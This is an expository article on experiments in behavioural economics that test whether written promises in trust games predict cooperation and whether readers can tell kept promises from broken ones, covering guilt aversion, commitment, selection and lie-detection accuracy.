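# Can evaluators tell truthful from false written promises of cooperation?

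## What is a false promise, and how can an experiment detect one?

People often have to decide whether to rely on a written promise from someone they cannot supervise, such as an online seller or a new business partner. Economists study this decision with trust games, which participants play for real money. A Sender writes a message to a Receiver, who decides whether to rely on the Sender. The Sender then chooses whether to cooperate. Some studies add an Evaluator, an outsider who reads the message and predicts what the Sender did. Because the experimenter sees both the message and the Sender's choice, they can calculate the share of promises that Senders kept (the keep rate) and the share that readers believed (the trust rate). It is harder to determine whether the promises readers believed were the ones Senders kept.

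### The trust game

Bradley's *Investigating Trust Using Natural Language Processing* (2024) used a simple version, which he adapted from Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006). The Sender first writes a message, with no guidance on its content. The Receiver reads it and chooses Out or In. Out ends the game with 8 tokens for each player. If the Receiver chooses In, the Sender chooses between Left, which gives each player 12 tokens, and Right, which gives the Sender 24 and the Receiver nothing.

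Both players earn more from In and Left (12 tokens each) than from Out (8 each), so both can gain from trust. But the Sender earns even more from In and Right, which gives the Sender 24 and the Receiver 0. Game theorists predict the outcome by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and working back. A Sender who cares only about money picks Right. The Receiver expects this and picks Out, since 8 is better than 0, and both players finish with 8 tokens.

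Adding a message does not change this argument. Bradley notes that the game stays finite even with free text, because if a message can hold L characters and each can be any of 256 symbols, there are 256 to the power L possible messages. The players face the same payoffs after every message, so the same reasoning leads to Out.

### Why talk should be cheap

Economists call a message of this kind cheap talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, used the term for communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, kept those three conditions. Cheap talk does not directly change either person's payoff, but it can affect the outcome if the listener acts on it, leaving both people better or worse off. If their interests align, the speaker has no reason to mislead.

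Farrell and Rabin give two tests for when a listener should believe a statement of intent. A statement is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. If two colleagues want to have dinner together and don't much mind where, "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests, because a speaker who misleads her colleague eats alone.

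The message "I will choose Left" is neither self-signaling nor self-committing. It is not self-signaling because a Sender who plans Right gains more from being believed than one who really plans Left. If the Receiver believes the message and goes In, the first gains 16 tokens and the second gains 4 (12 instead of 8). It is not self-committing because Right still pays the Sender twice as much as Left after the Receiver has gone In. Farrell and Rabin reach the same conclusion about a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by slacking whatever the other does, though both earn more if both work than if both slack.

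All of this assumes that Senders are selfish, but Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. If some Senders keep their word because they would otherwise feel guilty or because they dislike lying, a promise might carry information. But selfish Senders have an incentive to make the same promise as honest ones, so the reader has to look for differences in how they word it.

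### Hiding the Sender's choice

In the token game, a Receiver who chose In and got nothing knows that the Sender chose Right. Charness and Dufwenberg wanted a game in which such a Receiver could not be sure what the Sender chose. In their main version, each player gets $5 if the Receiver chooses Out. If the Receiver chooses In, the Sender chooses Roll or Don't Roll. Don't Roll gives the Sender $14 and the Receiver nothing. Roll gives the Sender $10, while the Receiver's payoff depends on the roll of a six-sided die. The Receiver gets nothing on a 1 and $12 on any other number, which averages $10.

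A Receiver who gets nothing can't be certain whether the Sender cheated or cooperated and was unlucky. But a Sender who rolls leaves the Receiver with nothing only one time in six, while a Sender who doesn't roll does so every time. If the Receiver thought Roll and Don't Roll equally likely beforehand, the chance that the Sender rolled is therefore only one in seven after a zero.

Charness and Dufwenberg had in mind contracts in which an employer sees that a project failed but often cannot see whether the worker made an effort. A game that matches this situation cannot always reveal the Sender's choice through its outcome. Hiding the choice also makes it easier to tell whether the promise itself affects behavior, because Senders are less likely to behave well just because they fear their partner will find them out. The experimenters rolled a die for every Sender, whatever the Sender had chosen,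 so that nobody in the room could identify those who had declined to roll. In *Promises and lies*, Chen and Houser (2016) later replaced the die with a third player's decision.

The researcher can see the Sender's choice, but the Receiver cannot. Senders in the die game also had to choose before learning whether the Receiver had gone In, knowing that their choice would count only if the Receiver had. The researcher can therefore record Roll or Don't Roll for every message. If Senders had chosen only after the Receiver went In, keep rates would leave out the promises that Receivers didn't act on, which may well differ from the rest.

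### Broken promises and insincere ones

Researchers have to decide which messages are promises before they can count how many were kept. Chen and Houser told their Evaluators to count a message as a promise if the writer indicates that he or she will do something favourable to the reader or avoid harming the reader, or if the message gives the reader reason to expect this, and to count anything else as empty talk. Bradley was stricter and required a statement of future action that made sense in the game. He left out Senders who announced that they would take all the tokens, although grammatically they had promised something. Some messages are borderline under any rule, and whether these contain a promise that could be broken depends partly on the coder's judgment.

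Other cases are clear. In the messages that Charness and Dufwenberg published, one Sender wrote "Please choose In so we can get paid more", which they classed as empty talk. Another wrote "Choose in, I will roll dice" and explained the odds. The Receiver chose In, and the Sender chose Don't Roll.

That was a broken promise, meaning a promise followed by the uncooperative choice. The record of messages and choices does not show whether it was also insincere, meaning that the Sender did not intend to keep it when writing it.

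Ayres and Klass (2004), in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, point out that breaking a promise does not in itself make someone a liar, since a promise concerns the future and a lie misstates a fact. In many contexts, however, a person who promises to do something also represents that she intends to do it, and this can be false when she speaks. Ayres and Klass cite an English judge who held in 1885 that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". Breach alone does not prove that the intention was missing, because the promisor may have changed her mind. A Sender may also keep an insincere promise, if she writes it while planning to take everything but then feels bad and cooperates.

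Courts therefore look for facts from the time of the promise. Daily Journal's *The promise is the lie*, a guide for litigators, gives the example of Lazar v. Superior Court (1996), a California case in which an employer promised a recruit a secure position and significant pay increases. According to the recruit's complaint, the employer was at the time planning a merger that would eliminate the position, and its policy capped annual raises at 2 to 3 percent.

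Experimenters rarely have evidence like that, but in a one-shot game they need it less. Bradley's participants took a median of about eight minutes over the entire task. In the die game, the Senders knew the payoffs before they wrote anything and did not learn the Receiver's decision before making their own. A Sender who writes "I will choose Left" and picks Right a few minutes later cannot point to changed circumstances, and most likely never meant it. Some may have been undecided while writing, and Ayres and Klass distinguish this state, not intending to perform, from intending not to perform. A few may have meant it and then been tempted by the 24 tokens. Broken and insincere promises therefore overlap largely in these games, though no one can say exactly how much.

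People also break promises because they are unable to keep them, but the laboratory almost eliminates this reason. In *Lying by promising*, Marsili (2016) describes a mechanic who promises to repair a car by next week and intends to try, but believes the damage is so bad that he will almost certainly fail. Marsili counts this promise as insincere too, because he thinks a sincere speaker must both intend to do what he promises and not believe that he won't. The distinction between intention and belief matters little in a trust game, because choosing Left takes no skill and a Sender who intends to choose it has no reason to expect to fail.

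A promise that takes months to keep can be sincere when made and still be broken. A builder who promises in March to finish a house by September may mean it, then lose half the crew in June or find that materials cost twice as much. If the house is unfinished in September, the client knows that the builder broke the promise but has learned little about what the builder intended in March. Results from an hour-long game therefore apply most directly to promises that the writer could keep at once, at a known cost.

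### Two questions about the same message

Readers cannot see intentions, so they have to rely on cues, the observable features of the text. *Cue use* is how strongly a cue influences readers' belief, and *cue validity* is how strongly it predicts the Sender's behaviour.

Suppose an experimenter collects 100 promises, 50 of which contain an exclamation mark. Readers trust 35 of the 50 with the mark and 20 of the 50 without it, so cue use is 30 percentage points (70 percent against 40). If the Senders kept 30 promises in each group, cue validity is zero, and the mark doesn't help readers predict which promises will be kept. If the Senders instead kept 20 of the promises with the mark and 40 of those without it, the mark would be informative, but readers would be placing more trust in the promises that were less likely to be kept.

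The data for the two measures come from different people. Cue use comes from the decisions of Receivers or Evaluators, while a researcher could measure validity without showing the messages to anyone. Chen and Houser therefore set out separately to find what makes readers trust a message and what distinguishes the promises that writers keep, and then to see whether readers respond correctly. Bradley likewise tested predictors of trust and trustworthiness separately. He also asked whether a cue adds anything to the literal meaning of the message, which he defines by whether the Sender announces Left, asks the Receiver to choose In, does both or does neither.

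### How likely must cooperation be?

A Receiver does not need certainty to rely on a promise. Let p be the probability that the Sender chooses Left. Going In earns the Receiver 12 tokens if the Sender chooses Left and nothing otherwise, so it earns 12p on average. Staying Out earns 8, so the break-even probability is 8/12, or two thirds. Above that, going In earns more on average.

For other payoffs, the probability of cooperation at which the Receiver breaks even by trusting the Sender is her payoff from Out minus her payoff if the Sender defects, divided by the difference between her payoffs under cooperation and defection. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran their game with $7 instead of $5 for staying Out, which raises this threshold considerably.

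| Game | Receiver's payoff from Out | Average payoff if the Sender cooperates | Payoff if the Sender defects | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley | 8 tokens | 12 tokens | 0 | 2/3 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg, lower Out payoff | $5 | $10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg, higher Out payoff | $7 | $10 | 0 | 7/10 |

These thresholds assume a Receiver who cares only about her own average earnings. A Receiver who dislikes risk will want better odds. One who also cares about the Sender may accept worse odds, because choosing In raises the two players' combined tokens from 16 to 24 whatever the Sender then chooses.

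So a promise can be more likely true than false and still not be worth relying on. Ayres and Klass (2006), in *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, argue that a promisee cares about intent because it bears on the probability of performance. They propose that courts read an ordinary promise as representing that performance is at least fifty percent likely. In the token game, relying on a promise with a fifty-percent chance of performance is worth 6 tokens, 2 fewer than staying Out.

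The invented promises with exclamation marks show how much a Receiver can gain from a valid cue. Senders kept 60 of the 100 promises, so a Receiver who always went In would average 7.2 tokens, less than by always staying Out. In the version where the mark predicts behaviour, Senders kept 80 percent of the promises without it, so going In on only those earns 9.6 tokens on average. An Evaluator who earns money for correct predictions and thinks a promise has a 60 percent chance of being true should predict that the Sender kept it, but a Receiver with the same belief should choose Out.

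## Are people who promise more likely to cooperate?

In trust games with free-form messages, Senders who promise to cooperate usually cooperate more often than Senders who write something else or nothing. A Receiver can therefore learn something from the presence of a promise, before considering its wording. Economists disagree about why promisers cooperate more, and the answer affects whether a Receiver gains anything by asking for a promise.

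### Promises in the die game

Charness and Dufwenberg ran their die game at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 15 sessions of 24 to 36 people. In some sessions, nobody could write anything. In others, each Sender could write to the Receiver on a sheet of paper before the Receiver chose In or Out.

More Senders chose Roll when they could write to Receivers than when nobody could write. The share rose from 44 percent (20 of 45) to 67 percent (28 of 42) when staying Out paid $5, and from 25 percent (12 of 48) to 49 percent (24 of 49) when it paid $7. Receivers also became more trusting. The share who went In rose from 56 to 74 percent in the $5 version and from 23 to 47 percent in the $7 version. In further $5 sessions, Receivers wrote to Senders instead, and only 39 percent of Senders chose Roll, so the gain seems to depend on the Sender writing.

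Charness and Dufwenberg then divided the Senders into those who promised and those who didn't, counting blank sheets as no promise. Across the two versions, 38 of the 48 Senders who promised chose Roll (79 percent), compared with 14 of the 43 who didn't promise (33 percent). Of the Senders who cooperated, 73 percent had promised, compared with 26 percent of those who defected. Promises were nearly three times as common among cooperators, so a promise is useful evidence of cooperation but far from proof.

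Most of that gap comes from the $7 version, where 83 percent of promisers and 16 percent of the others rolled. In the $5 version the figures were 75 and 56 percent, but with 42 Senders that difference could well be chance. Both figures are above the $5 version's break-even probability of 50 percent, so a Receiver who cared only about her average earnings could have gone In without reading the message. In the $7 version the break-even probability is 70 percent, so going In raised her average earnings after a promise but lowered them otherwise.

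### Guilt aversion

Charness and Dufwenberg explain these results by guilt aversion. A guilt-averse Sender dislikes letting the Receiver down, and feels guiltier the more she thinks the Receiver expected of her. Her guilt therefore depends on her *second-order belief*, her belief about what the Receiver believes.

In their model, τ is the probability that the Sender thinks the Receiver assigns to Roll. Roll is worth $10 to the Receiver on average and Don't Roll is worth nothing, so the Sender thinks the Receiver expects 10τ dollars and will be disappointed by that amount if she doesn't roll. Her guilt is γ times the disappointment, where γ measures how sensitive she is to guilt. Don't Roll is then worth 14 − 10γτ to her and Roll is worth 10, so she rolls if 10γτ is greater than 4.

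A Sender with a γ of 0.6 defects if she thinks the Receiver puts the chance of Roll at 50 percent, because guilt lowers the value of Don't Roll by only $3, to $11. If she thinks the Receiver puts it at 80 percent, guilt lowers the value by $4.80, to $9.20, and she cooperates. Writing a promise could therefore lead her to keep it, because she assumes that the Receiver now expects more, and the added guilt means she no longer wants to defect.

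After everyone had chosen, Charness and Dufwenberg asked Receivers to guess what share of Senders had rolled. They asked Senders to guess the average guess of the Receivers who had gone In, and paid $5 for any guess within five percentage points of the correct figure. In all five treatments, Senders who rolled guessed higher on average than Senders who didn't. In the $5 version with messages from Senders, the averages were 73 percent for those who rolled and 45 percent for those who didn't.

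This fits guilt aversion, but it also fits a simpler explanation. A Sender who has already decided to roll may assume that other people can tell what she is like, so her decision would shape her belief rather than the reverse. Promising also moved beliefs only modestly. Senders who promised guessed 63 percent on average and the others guessed 55, while the two groups' cooperation rates differed by 46 percentage points.

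### A preference for keeping one's word

People may also keep promises simply because they promised. On this view, which economists call the commitment-based explanation, a Sender would feel bad about breaking her word whatever the Receiver expected. The die game cannot separate this explanation from guilt aversion, because a promise also raises the Receiver's expectations.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated them by switching partners. He dropped the choice between In and Out, so the Receiver had no decision to make. Pairs of students at a laboratory in Jena exchanged short messages, knowing that the computer might pick either of them to choose between Roll and Don't Roll. Most promised to roll if picked. The computer then gave half of the chosen Senders a new partner, who had been chatting with somebody else. Senders knew about the switch and could read their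 new partner's earlier conversation, and nearly all did. Receivers did not know whether they had a new partner.

A Receiver who had read a promise therefore expected as much after a switch as before it, and the Sender knew this. Guilt aversion predicts that Senders would treat a new partner who had received someone else's promise as well as a partner who had received their own. If Senders care about keeping their own word, they should treat the new partner worse.

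Senders who had promised rolled in 73 percent of cases (227 of 309) when they kept their partner, and in 54 percent (129 of 238) when they were switched to someone who had received another person's promise. Their second-order beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.80 and 0.76, a difference that was not statistically significant. Vanberg also found that senders believed new partners who had received a promise expected more than those who hadn't, but rolled at about the same rate for both.

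These figures are strong evidence that guilt aversion is not the whole explanation. The data consist of 768 decisions by 192 people, but participants in a session met one another over eight rounds, so Vanberg treated each of his six sessions as a single independent observation.

### Selection

A third possibility is what economists call selection, in which the promise changes nobody's behaviour but cooperative people are more willing to write one.

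Suppose 60 of 100 Senders promise to cooperate. Forty of them do, as do 10 of the 40 who made no promise, so the cooperation rates are 67 and 25 percent. Two explanations fit these figures. Perhaps 50 Senders were going to cooperate anyway, and most of them said so. Or perhaps only a quarter of each group would have cooperated unprompted, and another 25 Senders cooperated because they had written a promise. An experimenter could distinguish the two by banning promises, since 50 Senders would still cooperate in the first case but only 25 in the second.

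In *Promises as Commitments*, Ismayilov and Potters (2012) ran the die game, with payoffs in euros, with 108 pairs at Tilburg University. Every Sender could write a message by hand, knowing that it had a one-in-two chance of reaching the Receiver. The experimenters publicly drew half of the Senders' identification numbers and delivered those Senders' messages. The other Receivers got an empty sheet. Senders then chose Roll or Don't Roll, knowing whether their message had been delivered.

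Among Senders whose message never arrived, 39 percent of those who had promised cooperated (14 of 36), compared with 11 percent of the others (2 of 18). Guilt aversion predicts no such difference, because a promise that nobody reads cannot raise anybody's expectations. Second-order beliefs were the same on average in both groups. When the message did arrive, 59 percent of promisers cooperated (20 of 34), compared with 45 percent of the others (9 of 20). Ismayilov and Potters concluded that people want to keep their word even when nobody has read it.

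Selection predicts the same pattern, since a cooperative person remains cooperative when her message isn't delivered. Ismayilov and Potters answered this objection. Their data suggested that some Senders made no promise and cooperated only because their message was delivered. These Senders would have done better to promise, because Receivers went In after 76 percent of promises and only 55 percent of other messages. If the promise wasn't delivered, they could have broken it, unless they were reluctant to break even an unread promise. Their decision not to promise therefore suggested that they were. But the argument requires Senders to have worked all this out before writing, which seems unlikely.

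Ismayilov and Potters later changed their minds and substantially revised *Promises as commitments* as *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2015). They added a control treatment in which Senders could write messages but could not make promises, and found that the ban did not lower average cooperation. They concluded that promises do not make people trustworthy, and that cooperators are just more likely to send them.

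This is the most direct test of selection, because it compares people who could promise with people who couldn't, rather than those who chose to promise with those who chose not to. The result is null, but in groups the size of those in the original experiment (54 Senders each), a real drop of ten percentage points could easily go undetected by chance.

Selection alone also doesn't easily explain Charness and Dufwenberg's averages. The overall share of Senders choosing Roll rose by more than 20 points in both versions, but it should have stayed the same if messages only revealed who was already going to cooperate. In Ismayilov and Potters' first experiment, 45 percent of Senders who made no promise cooperated if their message arrived, compared with 11 percent if it didn't. Even among Senders who left the sheet blank, four of seven rolled when the Receiver got the sheet, and none of seven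 did when the Receiver got nothing. Ismayilov and Potters suggest that passing something to the other person makes that person feel less distant. Contact may therefore raise cooperation in general, while selection explains the difference between promisers and everyone else.

Vanberg's data are harder to reconcile with selection. If promisers were simply nicer people, they should have been nicer to their new partners too. But across all the switched pairs, Senders rolled 54 percent of the time whether they had promised their first partner (158 of 294) or not (49 of 90). A promise helped predict how the writer would treat the person she had made it to, but not how she would treat a new partner. Switching partners cannot rule out another form of selection, in which people promise when they like a particular partner and that liking explains both the promise and the cooperation.

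### Asking for a promise

The reason promises correlate with cooperation may not matter to a Receiver who only wants to predict a Sender's choice, but it matters when she decides whether to ask for a promise. Under selection, a promise indicates what kind of person wrote it only while uncooperative people don't send one. If they learn that promises earn trust, they will promise too, and promises will no longer help her predict who will cooperate. If people care about keeping their word, asking for a promise should make some of them cooperate who otherwise wouldn't. Guilt aversion should have the same effect, but only if the Sender thinks the Receiver believes her.

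In *Bare promises* (2010), Charness and Dufwenberg no longer let Senders write their own messages. Each Sender chose between a blank sheet and a prepared statement, "I promise to choose Roll". The prepared promise did not promote trust or cooperation. Ismayilov and Potters (2017) report in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises* that Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by a lack of guilt. Receivers don't believe such a promise and Senders don't expect to be believed, so breaking it causes little guilt. Selection would instead explain the result by the fact that a prepared sentence is as easy for a defector to send as for a cooperator. The result is a problem for the simplest form of the commitment view, since a Sender who sends the prepared statement has still given her word.

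In *Bare promises*, the experimenter made the request. Ismayilov and Potters studied what happens when it comes from the person who will rely on the promise. In their main treatment, with 84 pairs in Amsterdam, the Receiver wrote first and the Sender replied. In a smaller comparison treatment, only the Sender wrote. Of the 84 Receivers, 61 asked the Sender to promise or simply to roll, and 58 of those 61 Senders promised.

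When Receivers asked for a promise, more Senders made one, but Senders did not cooperate more often. Promising rose from 70 percent when only the Sender could write to 95 percent when the Receiver had asked. Senders cooperated in 50 percent of the pairs where only they could write (15 of 30) and in 49 percent of the pairs where the Receiver had asked (30 of 61). They kept half of the promises that Receivers had asked for. Receivers could learn almost nothing from these promises, because nearly every defector had also made one.

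Receivers put more trust in promises they had asked for, going In after 86 percent of them, compared with 67 percent of the promises that Senders volunteered in the comparison treatment. When asked how likely they were to get €12 if they went In, Receivers who had asked for and received a promise said 63 percent on average. The true figure was about 42 percent, because Senders kept half of these promises and the die failed one time in six. Receivers of volunteered promises said 50 percent, close to the 48 percent implied by their Senders' behaviour. Asking for a promise seems to have reassured Receivers without giving them a better reason to be confident. Going In on a promise they had asked for earned them about €5 on average, and staying Out also paid €5.

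The test of whether promising *causes* cooperation was weak, so this evidence supports selection less strongly than it seems to. In the comparison treatment, 57 percent of promisers and 33 percent of the others cooperated. Even if promising caused that whole gap, raising the share of promisers from 70 to 95 percent would have increased cooperation by only about six percentage points. Ismayilov and Potters had calculated the experiment's power to detect a difference of 30 points, so it was far too small to detect one of six.

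They still advise Receivers to ask. Senders rolled in only 30 percent of the pairs where the Receiver could have asked and didn't, and only one of the nine Senders who volunteered no promise in those pairs cooperated. But the difference between 30 and 49 percent was not statistically significant. Receivers also chose whether to ask, and those who didn't may have put the Sender off with colder or blank messages.

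### Where the dispute stands

The correlation is better supported than any explanation of its cause. Promisers cooperated more often than other Senders in each of these comparisons, although several of the groups are tiny.

| Experiment | Cooperation among promisers | Cooperation among other Senders |
|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg, $5 for Out | 75% (18 of 24) | 56% (10 of 18) |
| Charness and Dufwenberg, $7 for Out | 83% (20 of 24) | 16% (4 of 25) |
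| Vanberg, same partner | 73% (227 of 309) | 52% (39 of 75) |
| Ismayilov and Potters, message delivered | 59% (20 of 34) | 45% (9 of 20) |
| Ismayilov and Potters, message not delivered | 39% (14 of 36) | 11% (2 of 18) |
| Ismayilov and Potters, only the Sender writes | 57% (12 of 21) | 33% (3 of 9) |
| Ismayilov and Potters, Receiver writes first | 49% (35 of 72) | 17% (2 of 12) |

Fear of the experimenter's disapproval is an unlikely explanation. Ismayilov and Potters cite a study in which Deck and colleagues repeated the die game under a double-blind procedure, meant to stop the experimenters from linking choices to individuals. The results were similar to Charness and Dufwenberg's.

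Later work on why promisers cooperate more has moved away from looking for a single motive. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation*, identify three motives for keeping promises, one of which is a sense of duty that holds whatever the other person expects. This supports Vanberg's main claim but doesn't make guilt aversion irrelevant. It also doesn't settle the disagreement with Ismayilov and Potters, because a person who feels bound by her promise might have cooperated without making one. The evidence best supports the view that some people do feel bound by what they write, but that an observer who attributes the whole difference in cooperation between promisers and others to the promise will overestimate its effect.

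How well a promise predicts cooperation also depends on who makes it. Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, had individuals and two-person teams play a trust game with a hidden choice like the one in the die game. As in earlier studies, individuals who promised were more likely to cooperate. Teams promised just as often but consistently broke their promises. When team members could not talk to each other, they kept their promises more often than individuals did, so discussion between partners seems to lead teams to break them. A Receiver who had learned from individuals how much to trust a promise would have put too much trust in teams that could confer.

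## How accurately do readers separate kept promises from broken ones?

Readers trust promises more than other messages, and rightly so, because promisers cooperate more often. They are much worse at telling which promisers will keep their word. The most direct evidence comes from Chen and Houser, who paid students to read 80 handwritten messages and predict what each writer had done.

### A game with three players

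In Chen and Houser's game, player A first decides whether to form a partnership with player B. If A declines, A and B get $5 each and player C gets $10. If A accepts, B can stay with A, which gives all three $10, or turn to C in the hope of earning more. If B turns to C, C chooses between Left, which rewards B for the move, and Right, which leaves A and B with nothing. A selfish C picks Right, so B should foresee this and stay with A.

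C sent messages to B before play began, so C is the Sender and B is the Receiver. C does better if B makes the move, so every C has a reason to promise Left.

Chen and Houser collected the messages in two settings. In the first, which produced 20 messages, only C could write. In the second, which produced 60, B first wrote to A, and the experimenter then announced that C could write to B as well. Persuading B was harder in the second setting, because B might already have told A that he or she would stay. Messages made Receivers more likely to turn to C in both settings. Without messages, 24 percent did so, compared with 68 percent in the first setting and 52 percent in the second.

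The Evaluators were 93 students at George Mason University who had never played the game. Twenty-two read the set of 20 messages, and the other 71 read the set of 60. They studied the game's instructions and took a quiz on them, then read scans of the handwritten messages in random order. Nobody told them what any player had chosen.

The Evaluators first classified each message as a promise or as empty talk. No outside fact can settle whether such an answer is correct, so Chen and Houser picked two messages at random and paid each Evaluator for matching the group's median answer, which is the majority answer when there are only two categories. An Evaluator who wants the money should therefore report how most people would read the message, even if she reads it differently. Chen and Houser argue that the typical answer of many strangers is also a reasonable guide to how the Sender expected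 the Receiver to understand the message.

In the second task, evaluators guessed whether the Sender had chosen Left or Right. Chen and Houser picked another two messages at random and paid for guesses that matched the Sender's choice. Evaluators earned $18 on average for about an hour, including $5 for turning up.

### What the Evaluators got right

Evaluators classed 62 messages as promises and 18 as empty talk.

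| Messages | Number | Trust rate | Senders who cooperated | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 62 | 71% | 58% | 53% |
| Empty talk | 18 | 28% | 33% | 62% |
| All | 80 | 61% | 53% | 56% |

Evaluators trusted promises far more than empty talk, and promisers cooperated more often (36 of 62, compared with 6 of 18 senders of empty talk). Part of the difference in trust may come from the procedure. Chen and Houser's definition of a promise includes any message that gives the Receiver reason to expect favourable treatment, so a message that readers find convincing is more likely to count as a promise. Evaluators also classified the messages before making predictions, which may have made them distinguish promises from empty talk more sharply than a Receiver reading a single message would.

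Evaluators had almost no success telling kept promises from broken ones. In Chen and Houser's regression, which held constant features such as length, Evaluators trusted broken promises 2 percentage points less than kept ones, with a standard error of 3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The regression used the share of Evaluators who trusted each message, and dozens of people had read most of the messages. Pooling many readers' guesses can cancel out individual mistakes, but it did not produce a useful ranking of the promises here.

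The estimate doesn't rule out a small ability to tell kept promises from broken ones. With 36 kept promises and 26 broken ones, the data are compatible with anything from about 8 points less trust in broken promises to about 4 points more. Chen and Houser also caution that they studied one game in one culture, and that all the promises concerned money.

Evaluators trusted 71 percent of promises, and Senders kept only 58 percent. The paper concludes that Evaluators were too optimistic, but these figures don't show that they overestimated how likely the average promise was to be kept. Evaluators who correctly gave every promise a 58 percent chance of being kept should have trusted every one. The actual Evaluators' mistake was to distrust 29 percent of the promises without being able to tell which ones would be broken.

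### How good is 56 percent?

A success rate of 56 percent has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. Chen and Houser calculate that rate for someone who guesses at random but picks Left 61 percent of the time, as the Evaluators did. Senders chose Left 53 percent of the time. The guesser is right when both pick Left (0.61 × 0.53 = 0.32) or both pick Right (0.39 × 0.47 = 0.18), which adds up to 51 percent of the time before rounding.

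The Evaluators' 56 percent is significantly above this benchmark only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the 5 percent most researchers use. Chen and Houser found that the Evaluators did no better than chance on promises alone, but that their 62 percent on empty talk was significantly better than chance, again at the 10 percent level.

The second of these results depends on using the same 51 percent benchmark for both kinds of message. Chen and Houser do not calculate a separate benchmark for each kind, but their table makes it possible. For promises, random guessing at the Evaluators' own trust rate would be right 53 percent of the time (0.71 × 0.58 + 0.29 × 0.42), the same as the Evaluators' actual accuracy. For empty talk, it would be right 57 percent of the time, because Evaluators usually guessed Right and most of these Senders had chosen it. Evaluators did 5 points better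 than that, but the difference is smaller than its standard error of 6. So nearly all of their advantage over the 51 percent benchmark seems to come from treating the two kinds of message differently.

Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, raise a more basic objection to this formula, which earlier researchers had also used. Unless exactly half of the Senders cooperate, anyone can beat the benchmark by always giving the more common answer. An Evaluator who predicted that every promise was true would have been correct on 58 percent of them, 5 points better than the actual Evaluators. One who predicted that every writer of empty talk defected would have been correct 67 percent of the time.

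These two answers can be combined into a single rule, which is to believe every promise and no empty talk. Chen and Houser don't test this rule, but by their counts it would have been right about 48 of 80 messages, or 60 percent: the 36 kept promises and the 12 messages of empty talk whose writers defected. The Evaluators, who read the full messages, were right 56 percent of the time. That gap is small enough to be chance, and the comparison is a little unfair to the Evaluators because they did not know that Senders had kept more than half of their promises. Still, they did no better than a rule that requires no judgment of anyone's honesty.

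Readers who can recognise promises but can't tell which are more likely to be kept should treat every promise the same way. If 58 percent of promises are kept, a Receiver should stay Out after every promise in Bradley's token game, where going In breaks even at a keep rate of two thirds, and go In after every promise in the $5 version of the die game, where the break-even rate is one half.

### Lie detection in general

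Chen and Houser's result seems less surprising given the research on lie detection. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or equipment such as a polygraph. They were right 54 percent of the time on average, when guessing would usually have given 50 percent.

Readers correctly judged 61 percent of true statements and 47 percent of lies. Much of that difference reflects a general tendency to believe people, since they believed about 53 percent of the lies. The gap between the shares of truths and lies they believed, about 9 percentage points, is a better measure of how well they told the two apart.

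Few experiments departed far from the average of 54 percent. Judges were right 73 percent of the time in the most successful group and 31 percent in the least successful, but Bond and DePaulo attribute much of this spread to small samples. After allowing for sampling error, they estimated that accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of only 4.5 points. Relative to how much judges differ from one another, the average effect is larger than about 60 percent of the effects in social psychology, and psychologists do not consider it trivial. But accuracy of 54 percent is little help to a reader judging a single message.

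Reading a statement instead of watching the speaker does not seem to make people less accurate. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between people who read transcripts, those who heard recordings and those who both saw and heard the speaker. People who watched silent video did worse than those who read transcripts, but this finding rests on only ten comparisons.

Most of these experiments differ from trust games in two ways. First, the researchers usually told people to lie, whereas Senders in a trust game decide for themselves. People who choose to deceive may be those who are good at it, and *Deception choice and self-selection* (Konrad, Lohse and Qari, 2014) examines this kind of self-selection. Second, a Sender who breaks a promise may have meant it when writing it, in which case even a perfect lie detector would not detect a lie. Both differences should make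 broken promises harder to spot than ordinary laboratory lies, which fits the smaller gap that Chen and Houser found.

### Promises on television

Belot and colleagues found that people who watched a Dutch game show did slightly better. At the end of each episode, two finalists could each make a short speech to the other before choosing whether to share or grab a pot of money (median €1,683). If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything.

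The Evaluators were 169 people in Utrecht and Amsterdam, mostly students, and each typically watched four or six episodes. They stated the probability that each finalist would share, to the nearest ten percentage points, and the researchers paid them under a rule that made it most profitable to report what they believed. Asking for probabilities avoids the difficulty with Chen and Houser's yes-or-no guesses, because an Evaluator can rate one player slightly more honest than another even if she expects both to share.

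On average, Belot and colleagues' Evaluators rated players who shared as 7 percentage points more likely to share than players who grabbed. When the researchers counted any rating above 50 percent as a yes and the rest as a no, accuracy was 52 percent, no different from chance. Yes-or-no guesses can therefore hide a slight ability to tell the two groups apart, and Chen and Houser's data cannot rule one out. But Belot and colleagues' Evaluators could see the players as well as hear their promises. For example, they correctly expected women to share more often than men, and a reader of an unsigned note may not know the writer's sex.

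Evaluators made less use of the promises than they could have. Players who volunteered a promise shared 73 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for those who made no promise, but evaluators raised their estimates of the chance of sharing by only about 5 percentage points after a voluntary promise. They also could not tell which of these promises were true. After the speeches, they gave honest promisers an average 56 percent chance of sharing and dishonest ones 53 percent.

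Sometimes the host asked a player directly whether he or she would share. All but one of these players said yes, but only 26 percent of those who said yes shared, so the answers were as uninformative as the promises that Receivers asked for in Ismayilov and Potters' experiment. Yet Belot and colleagues report that their Evaluators could tell the true answers from the false ones. After the question, Evaluators became 10 points more confident in the honest players and 4 points less confident in the liars. Belot and colleagues call this the Columbo effect, after the television detective who surprises suspects with one last question, and suggest that people find it harder to disguise a lie they have not prepared.

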